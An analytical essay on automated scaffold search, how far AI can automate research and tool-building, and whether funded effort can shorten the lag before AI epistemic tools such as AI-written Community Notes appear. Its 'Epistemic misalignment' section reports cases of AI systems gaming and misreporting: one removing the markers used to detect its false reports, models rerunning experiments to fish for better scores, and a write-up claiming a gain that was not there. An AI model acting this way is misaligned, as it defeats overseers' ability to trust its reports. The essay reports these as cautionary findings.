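Suppose a parliamentary clerk wants to know whether a witness has contradicted earlier evidence. The clerk could ask a general agent, which plans the work, searches the old transcripts and gives an answer. Nobody writes a scaffold, but the office has no tool to reuse at the next hearing. The clerk could instead ask a coding agent to write a program that checks every witness. The office could reuse that program, but a person would have to decide what it should do and judge whether it works. A third option is a system that searches for a good scaffold itself. It would write many versions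 of the program, test each on old hearings where someone has already listed the contradictions, and develop the versions that score best.

General agents make some scaffolds unnecessary, and coding agents make the others easier to write. Only scaffold search automates the choice of which steps, searches and checks a task needs.

### How a system searches for scaffolds

Hu, Lu and Clune introduced a simple version in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). It works in a loop:

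1. People supply an archive of known scaffolds, such as one that makes a model reason step by step and one in which several copies of a model debate.
2. A model called the meta agent (here GPT-4) reads the archive, including each scaffold's score, and writes a new scaffold as a short program.
3. It reviews its draft for originality and mistakes, and repairs the program if it crashes.
4. Software runs the new scaffold on a set of test problems and adds it to the archive with its score.

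The scaffolds ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model. The best scaffold from the search solved 53.4% of school math problems in several languages, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed one. On a reading test, it scored 79.4 compared with 65.8. Its advantage was much smaller on hard science questions, probably because GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer them with any scaffold. Current models solve nearly all of these kinds of math problems without a scaffold.

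In that system the meta agent never changed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed this limit in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), where a coding agent edits its own code. The software picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies a task it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. The model's weights stay the same.

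After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software bugs, up from 20% for the first agent. On a second set of programming exercises, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had given itself better ways to view and edit files, and had started writing several fixes and choosing among them. When the researchers froze the part that proposes changes, the score on the software bugs reached only 39%, and when they kept only the latest version instead of an archive, it reached 23%.

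The first agent was very basic, which makes the gain look larger. Anthropic's engineers had reached 49% in October 2024 with the same model and a simple hand-written scaffold, though on a somewhat different selection of bugs. So the search did about as well as competent people had. It took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

Automated search has since beaten the best human work on some tasks that a program can score. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a January 2026 system that produced a version of a small program used in protein-structure prediction that was more than 15% better than the best human one. Expert engineers found its strategy similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". TTT-Discover also trains its model during the search, so not all of the gain comes from a scaffold. AI systems have contributed to four recent improvements in a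 public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But one of the deepest improvements came from people, whose new training method cut the time by 21% in October 2024.

### Has an agent built a forecaster or a research tool?

Nobody seems to have published a test comparing a whole forecaster or research assistant built by an agent with human-built ones. Some narrower experiments come close. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 20 tasks from language-model research, some of which involve building scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, with large gains.

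In forecasting, the closest experiment to a model building its own scaffold is Wilson's prompt optimiser at Metaculus. The prompt it produced for GPT-4.1 did worse than the usual prompt on live questions in Fall 2025.

Luck may explain some disappointments of this kind. A system might test 100 equally good scaffolds, each with the 4-point margin of error of a leading Metaculus bot. If their errors were independent, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was. That is as large as the smallest lead over Metaculus's baseline among the five best scaffolded bots in Fall 2025. A developer can correct for this by testing the winner on new questions, but then has to wait for them to resolve or trust a backtest.

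Metaculus's tournaments would be a good place for a proper test. An organiser could give a coding agent the public template bot, a fixed budget and a single instruction to build the best forecaster it can, then enter the result unchanged. Running a prize-winning bot for a season cost about $420, so at that rate ten entries would cost about $4,200.

### How much of the development work can models do?

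Some of the best forecasting bots took people under 40 hours to build. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives these times as 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. If the figure kept growing about ninefold a year, as it did from o1 to GPT-5.2, it would pass 40 hours within seven months of Opus 4.6. But if a model succeeds only half the time, someone still has to notice its failures. The measure is also becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

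In METR's randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants could tell immediately whether the program ran faster, so the gain may be smaller on work that is harder to score.

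Models do worse when they also have to come up with the idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the human method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one.

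Newer models that had probably read the human paper in training did better but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest after partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

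Writing a forecasting bot is much easier than inventing a training method, so these failures don't show that models can't build tools. Ordinary office work may be a closer comparison. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 65% on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier trial by Epoch researcher Anson Ho. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested the two newest models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

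Professional software development still needs a lot of human work, even at AI companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If each of the other 12% used to take an average amount of staff time, handing them over completely would speed up the work by only about 14%. Any larger gain would require reducing the human work on the remaining 88%.

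By late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so a person could still be steering most changes. Google had also released newer models since October, and Kavukcuoglu has an interest in making the laboratory's progress sound fast.

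Outsiders can't easily settle such questions. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by those who saw it.

### Why did hand-built scaffolds pull further ahead?

In Metaculus's tournaments, more of the hand-built bots finished ahead of the best one-prompt bot in 2026 than before. So plain models fell further behind scaffolded ones, though one might expect them to catch up if models are getting better at building scaffolds.

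These findings don't conflict, because Metaculus limits each of its one-prompt bots to a fixed search and a fixed prompt, so they can't build anything, however good their models are at programming. Outside entrants can use coding agents freely, and "hand-built" means only that a person was in charge. Better coding models could therefore increase the lead of scaffolded bots by letting hobbyists build in a weekend what used to take a month. Metaculus hasn't measured how much of this happened.

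Scaffolds also increasingly contain agents that plan their own work. GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring 2026 tournament, sends each question to several research services at once, including Perplexity's deep research product, according to its maker. It also has a model read the web pages that will settle the question. Its maker chose the services and decided how to combine their results, but didn't have to write the steps each service follows.

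### Where does the bottleneck move next?

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, written for Forethought in April 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden consider what might happen when AI does most of the work of developing epistemic tools. They argue that in 2024 the main limit on these tools was the quality of the underlying models, but by 2026 it was more often that nobody had put in the effort to build them. Once AI can supply that effort, anyone with enough computing power could build strong tools quickly, and computing power, people's trust, and ground truth for telling good tools from bad would become scarce. They expect the order in which these become scarce to vary between applications.

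There is a good case that development effort currently limits forecasting tools, because a hobbyist can still improve on a frontier model with a simple prompt in a few weeks of work. The case is weaker for institutions. American intelligence agencies had accurate forecasts for a decade and rarely cited them, so low trust and demand limited their use of forecasts long before AI could write software.

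Computing power doesn't seem to be the next limit on scaffolds. Prize-winning forecasting bots cost $1.40 per question to run. At that rate, testing 100 scaffolds on 300 resolved questions would cost about $42,000, which a small foundation could afford. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents that carry out a whole research project, also concluded that compute was not the bottleneck. Forethought also has more expensive work in mind, such as running large numbers of AI researchers and training specialised models, where large budgets could matter more.

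The need for ground truth is a more serious limit. Suppose a system tests 100 scaffolds for writing policy memos, each on 40 cases, and an expert needs half an hour to grade each memo. The grading would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, and cost $200,000 at $100 an hour. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden argue more generally that human judgement becomes disproportionately expensive as the rest of the work is automated. Google DeepMind likewise describes validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science.

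### Epistemic misalignment

A developer who can't afford human graders may let an AI judge score the scaffolds, which leads to the first of the two risks that most worry Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden. They call it epistemic misalignment, meaning that a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. This can happen even if the system has no hostile intent. For example, if people reward explanations that feel clarifying, a search will find the most persuasive explanations, whether or not they are right. AI judges can make this worse, because small errors in one generation of judges may grow in the next. A misaligned AI that sought power could also mislead people on purpose wherever they couldn't check its answers.

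The risk is greatest in conceptual research, where there is no agreed test of quality. One of Forethought's examples is whether digital minds are conscious. A wrong answer that convinced everyone could lead people to mistreat conscious machines or to hand the future to machines that feel nothing.

Milder versions have already occurred in systems that search for a high score. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's makers tried to stop it from falsely reporting that it had run its tools, one version removed the markers they used to detect the false reports. In Owen and Bye's test, both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better number by chance. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them in its write-up at all.

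Researchers noticed these cases because they could inspect the code and rerun the experiments. The cases support the mechanism that Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden describe, but we can't tell from them how often it would go unnoticed where such checks aren't possible. In short-range forecasting, outcomes eventually reveal a bad tool, and Forethought considers the risk smaller there.

### Trust lock-in

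The other main risk is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others use, so an early but mediocre tool could become hard to displace. It might recommend itself over its rivals because its owner would profit. Someone with an agenda could also build a tool that only appears neutral.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think this matters most for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one has required editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which they think responsible organisations tend to have more of. If computing power can replace much of that work, irresponsible builders can catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden propose making the tools open to inspection, so that people can settle disputes about trust by looking at what a system did. Organisations that can't afford to build a leading tool could publish tests of tools built by others.

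They give no example of an AI tool that has kept people's trust after a clearly better one appeared. Lock-in also seems unlikely where buyers can see how well a tool scores. A trader whose forecaster falls behind, for example, loses money and has a reason to switch. Lock-in is more plausible for tools that people can't easily test, like the legal platform that the State Farm lawyer wrongly believed was checking its own citations. So both risks are smallest in the fields where scaffold search works best.

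### Which part of the lag gets shorter?

The elicitation stretch, the time between a model gaining an ability and someone having a prototype that uses it, should shrink most. If scored examples of a task already exist, an automated search could start testing scaffolds the day a new model comes out and finish within weeks. Without such examples, a coding agent can still write a prototype quickly, but someone has to think of the task and decide whether the output is any good.

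The product stretch should shrink less, because much of it isn't programming. Even an agent that writes perfect code needs a login to read paywalled journal articles. Suppose a 12-month project is half software and half interviews with users, negotiations over data and live tests. If AI makes the software work 1.8 times as fast, as in METR's pilot, the project still takes about 9.3 months.

Having models build their own scaffolds does little to shorten the uptake stretch and could even lengthen it. If agents make it easy to produce 50 rival tools and a ministry needs 20 hours to test each one, comparing them all takes 1,000 hours. In the invented example of the parliamentary tool, the three stretches took 8, 9 and 15 months. If agents had cut the first to 1 month and the second to 5, committees would have been using the tool routinely after 21 months instead of 32, and the 15 months of uptake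 would have made up 71% of the lag instead of 47%.

If the rules allow it, an individual clerk could ask a general agent about each witness and get answers months before the institution has a tool. Some mathematicians already seem to check their drafts with general agents. But the clerk would have to check each answer, and wouldn't know how often the agent misses a contradiction.

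## Is the lag long enough for deliberate effort to matter?

A foundation or a group of volunteers may pay for a tool so that people have it sooner. The gain from their effort is how much earlier the tool arrives than it would have without them.

### Why the gain is smaller than the lag

Suppose a model released in January 2025 can do a job, and a company will release a tool that does it in January 2026, a lag of 12 months. If a funded team starts in January 2025 and takes five months to build the tool, users get it in June, seven months early. If the team first spends four months noticing the opportunity and raising money, users get it in October, only three months early.

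If L is the lag, s the delay before the team starts and P the length of the project, the gain is L − s − P, or zero if that is negative. A team can also start before the model comes out by collecting data, writing tests and finding users. If everything is ready on release day, the gain is the full 12 months, which is the maximum because no earlier model could do the job.

The gain in routine use may be even smaller. If a ministry buys software only in April, it will start using a tool in April 2026 whether the company releases it in June 2025 or January 2026.

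The gap between a tool's release and that of the next comparable tool gives a rough estimate of how much sooner the first team's work got it to users. OpenAI's research agent followed Google's by less than two months, so without Google's work users would probably have waited less than two months longer. This estimate is too low if the second team copied the first, and too high if the second team slowed down because the first had already released its tool.

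### The argument for deliberate effort

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the best-known case for such effort in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which they wrote for Forethought in March 2025. They want to reduce the risk that advanced AI leads to a permanent catastrophe, and count epistemic tools among the applications that would help. Their argument has four premises:

1. Markets build valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible, but they leave gaps and take time.
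2. Deliberate effort may gain only weeks or a few months for profitable or fashionable tools. It may gain many months or even years for tools that pay badly, are hard to imagine or face some other obstacle.
3. Even a small gain can matter when AI is improving quickly.
4. Practical means exist, and a team can use most of them without anyone else's agreement.

They concluded that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such applications.

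In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) accepts most of this but wants only a few hundred more people in the field for now. She expects some projects to have very little effect and some to do harm. The profile draws extensively on Forethought's article, so it is not an independent check.

Qureshi's historical example is the mRNA vaccine, which arrived in late 2020 although the underlying technology was proven in the mid-2000s. However, nobody could have made a COVID vaccine before the virus appeared, and once governments wanted one, developers delivered it within a year. Much of the 15-year lag would therefore have remained even if a vaccine project had started earlier.

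### Where markets leave gaps

Research agents are commercially attractive. OpenAI launched one before it had released the underlying model, so an outside team could not have used that model to launch one sooner. Tools that draft statements a divided group can accept are much less commercially attractive. A model could draft such statements for small groups by November 2022, and four years later there is public code but no ready-made service. A team that had turned the first version into a service in five months would have made it available more than three and a half years ago. But no government process required such a service, so it might have had few users in that time.

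Popular products can also lag behind what AI models can do. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and reasoning tools, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) predicts that AI companies will by default stop their models from inventing papers and court cases, but leave subtler errors and biases that don't lose them customers. Research agents fit this prediction so far. Their links now mostly work, but the linked pages often don't support the agents' claims.

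The market could overtake a subsidised project, or the subsidy could merely replace work a company would have done. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts both risks, but argues that the market may take a year or two to adjust and that funders can choose tools companies have little commercial incentive to build. Such tools often have few willing buyers, however, in which case funders have to find users as well as pay for the software.

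### AI fact-checkers on X

AI-written fact-checks on X, formerly Twitter, show how these forces work together. In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, much as Polis looks for statements that every group supports.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) cites studies from 2024 onwards in which language models wrote notes comparable to people's. In June 2025, *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* proposed letting AI write notes while people still decided which ones to show. X began accepting notes from AI writers that July, according to the news site Indicator.

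A small team with philanthropic money then built the first AI writer to have a note approved. *World's First AI Community Note*, by the team's leader, nathanpmyoung, describes a simple scaffold in which one model searched the web and another wrote a note, checked that the cited page supported it, and filtered out weak notes. He called the result mediocre and doubted that his team would have done the work without its funders, who included the Future of Life Foundation.

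Someone else would probably have done it without the funding. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 93 AI-written notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, and 24 AI writers had contributed by late March. With so many other builders, the funding probably brought the first approved note forward by weeks or a few months. The team could have built the same bot before July 2025, but X wouldn't have accepted its notes. Only persuading X to change its rules sooner would have shortened that part of the lag.

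AI-written Community Notes spread quickly once X allowed them. Indicator found that eight AI writers produced 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* shows AI's share peaking at 58.8% on 5 May.

X also began competing with outside builders. By February 2026 it was testing notes that AI drafts at a volunteer's request, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that X released as open-source software. In October, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reported that X ran the six AI writers that dominated the programme. Indicator had described the leading bots in May as anonymous, so it is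 unclear when X took the lead. Either way, outside builders had little more than a year before X overtook them.

More money for AI writers would now achieve less than it did in 2025, because good notes are no longer the bottleneck. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters gave the AI notes about 0.89 and the human notes about 0.79. The AI notes' advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme. Yet X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. AI writers can start only after enough users have flagged a post, and late notes collect fewer ratings.

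R Street found the opposite pattern across the whole programme, where X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. People and AI write notes on different posts, so Li and Bakker's comparison is the fairer test of the notes themselves. But R Street also found that most notes of both kinds never get enough ratings for a verdict. Someone who wants more corrections to reach readers should therefore recruit raters, or persuade X to let AI writers start earlier.

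### Can a few months matter?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt value small gains mainly because such gains could change the order in which abilities arrive. For example, a tool for verifying an AI treaty is worth much more if it comes before the systems the treaty is meant to control.

Suppose a protective tool is equally likely to enter use at any time from 12 months before a danger arises to 12 months after. Introducing the tool three months earlier would then have a 3/24, or 12.5%, chance of moving it from after the danger to before it. Introducing it seven months earlier would raise that chance to 29%. A small gain usually leaves the order unchanged, so the third premise depends on how much harm the tool would prevent when the order does change.

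More ordinary harms build up month by month. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for 2025, for example, works out to about 12,000 invented references a month across four collections of scientific papers. If the collections had started checking every reference a month sooner, they might have kept out most of that month's 12,000. But software can look up a title without a language model. The delay was in getting publishers to use such software, and writing another checker would not have shortened that delay.

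### Money, methods and automation

The fourth premise lists four means: better data and tests, better scaffolds, more computing power for the chosen application, and work on obstacles outside AI, such as interfaces and reputation. Most of these need funding, and grants take time to get.

Coefficient Giving planned to give out $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years, and aimed to give applicants a first answer within six to eight weeks. If the lag is 12 months, a six-month project that starts after two months of review would deliver a tool four months sooner than it would otherwise have arrived, while a one-year project would gain no time. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* was better suited to short lags. The 12-week programme ended less than four months after its June 2025 application deadline,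 although 12 weeks is usually only enough time to build a prototype.

Philanthropic funding has gaps too. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposed projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

Work can also become obsolete before its benefits justify the effort, as older translation software did when deep learning arrived. Forethought advises funders to aim for near-term gains or to invest in things that will outlast any one method, such as good data sets. In scaffold builders' experience, too, access to data stays useful longest.

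Another objection is that AI will soon make these tools so cheap to build that early spending is wasted. Automation can shrink or increase the gain, depending on why the lag exists. If AI halves both the company's 12 months and the team's 5, the gain falls from 7 months to 3.5. But if the company still takes 12 months because nobody there has thought of the tool, and AI cuts the team's work to 1 month, the gain rises to 11. Automation therefore weakens the case for funding tools that companies already plan to build, but strengthens it for tools that nobody is planning.

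### Would it speed up AI in general?

People who want AI to advance more slowly may worry that better applications will attract money and talent to the whole field. Forethought replies that tools such as automated negotiators are peripheral to AI progress, and that while they might add to the excitement about AI, they would also draw skilled people away from building more powerful models. For tools that could speed up AI research itself, Forethought recommends weighing the benefit of having them sooner against having less time to prepare.

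80,000 Hours adds that better forecasting might improve AI systems' ability to plan, which could make them more dangerous. It suggests fact-checking as a safer choice. Like Coefficient Giving, it considers the overall effect of such projects small. Coefficient Giving's $10 million is less than 1% of the many billions that AI companies spend.

This reply is convincing for interfaces and single-task scaffolds, because they leave the underlying model unchanged. It is weaker for public data sets, because an AI company can train its general models on a large collection of resolved forecasting questions or researchers' working notes. Funders who choose data because it lasts are therefore also funding the work most likely to help AI companies.

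### Five proposed tools

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (December 2025) described five tools that could help people judge what to trust. None of them seems to exist in full yet, but people already use parts of several.

| Proposed tool | What it would do | Closest equivalent by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Show context that most readers find helpful beside misleading content anywhere online | Notes on X and on Meta's platforms |
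| Rhetoric highlighting | Mark misleading sentences and misused citations as people read or write | Separate checkers for citations and manuscripts |
| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises | Early prototypes, and contests that score forecasters |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI models for bias, flattery, manipulation and overconfidence | Tests of single qualities, such as forecasting accuracy |
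| Provenance tracing | Trace any claim back to the original evidence | Links from AI reports to web pages, which may not support the claim |

Forethought considers most of these tools technically feasible and expects adoption to be the harder problem. It estimates that an AI-written note costs 1 to 10 cents per post, which is trivial when thousands of people read it. Highlighting rhetoric for one reader is far more expensive. An hour's reading might cover 30 pages of 20 sentences, and five model calls per sentence at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each would use 3 million tokens. That hour would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. Falling prices could solve this without deliberate effort, so a funder might reasonably wait for them or start with text that many people read.

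Copying a successful tool to a new platform doesn't always make it succeed there. After a year and a half in the United States, Meta's Community Notes had 1.4 million contributors but only about 50,000 notes, or one for every 28 contributors (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. But notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the posts that one fact-checking website had debunked (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*).

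Forethought suggests reaching people who wouldn't look for such tools by building the tools into platforms they already use, or by offering them first to experts such as journalists and policy analysts. X's experience supports the first suggestion. AI writers went from being barred to producing half the visible notes in ten months because X placed their work under posts that people were already reading. A browser extension that did the same on every website would have to persuade each reader to install it.

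Provenance tracing is the hardest to start because it is most useful only once it covers many sources. Forethought proposes starting with parts that are useful on their own, such as software that splits a document into separate claims.

### When is a lag a window?

A lag gives deliberate effort a real window only under certain conditions:

- A model can do the task now, or will be able to by the time the tool is ready.
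- The team can raise money, build and test the tool before someone else would deliver it.
- The team can remove the actual obstacle, or knows someone who can.
- The intended users will adopt the tool while it is still better than the alternatives.

The elicitation stretch is the easiest to shorten, because a prototype can take little work. The first AI note appeared within about two months of X changing its rules. But where a task is easy to score or a platform invites entries, other builders are likely to be only weeks behind.

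Deliberate effort can achieve more in the product stretch of the lag when no company serves the people who would use a tool. The Free Law Project's citation checker, for example, is free to people who can't afford a commercial legal database. Such projects need a budget for maintenance and data access, which a short fellowship doesn't provide.

Uptake is often the longest part of the lag, but an outside developer has little control over it. British civil servants could test Consult on real consultations because they worked for the government that ran them. Outsiders can still help by paying for trials and staff time. Forethought recommends getting early versions into use even if they aren't very good, so that people become familiar with them and report problems. It doubts that this makes people more likely to get stuck with a bad tool, since some tool will always come first.

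Trials are a good use of funding because neither better models nor faster programming can shorten them. If a ministry won't rely on AI forecasts of asylum applications until it has compared them with its own for two years, starting the comparison a year sooner could bring routine use forward by a year. Building the forecaster three months faster would save three months at most.
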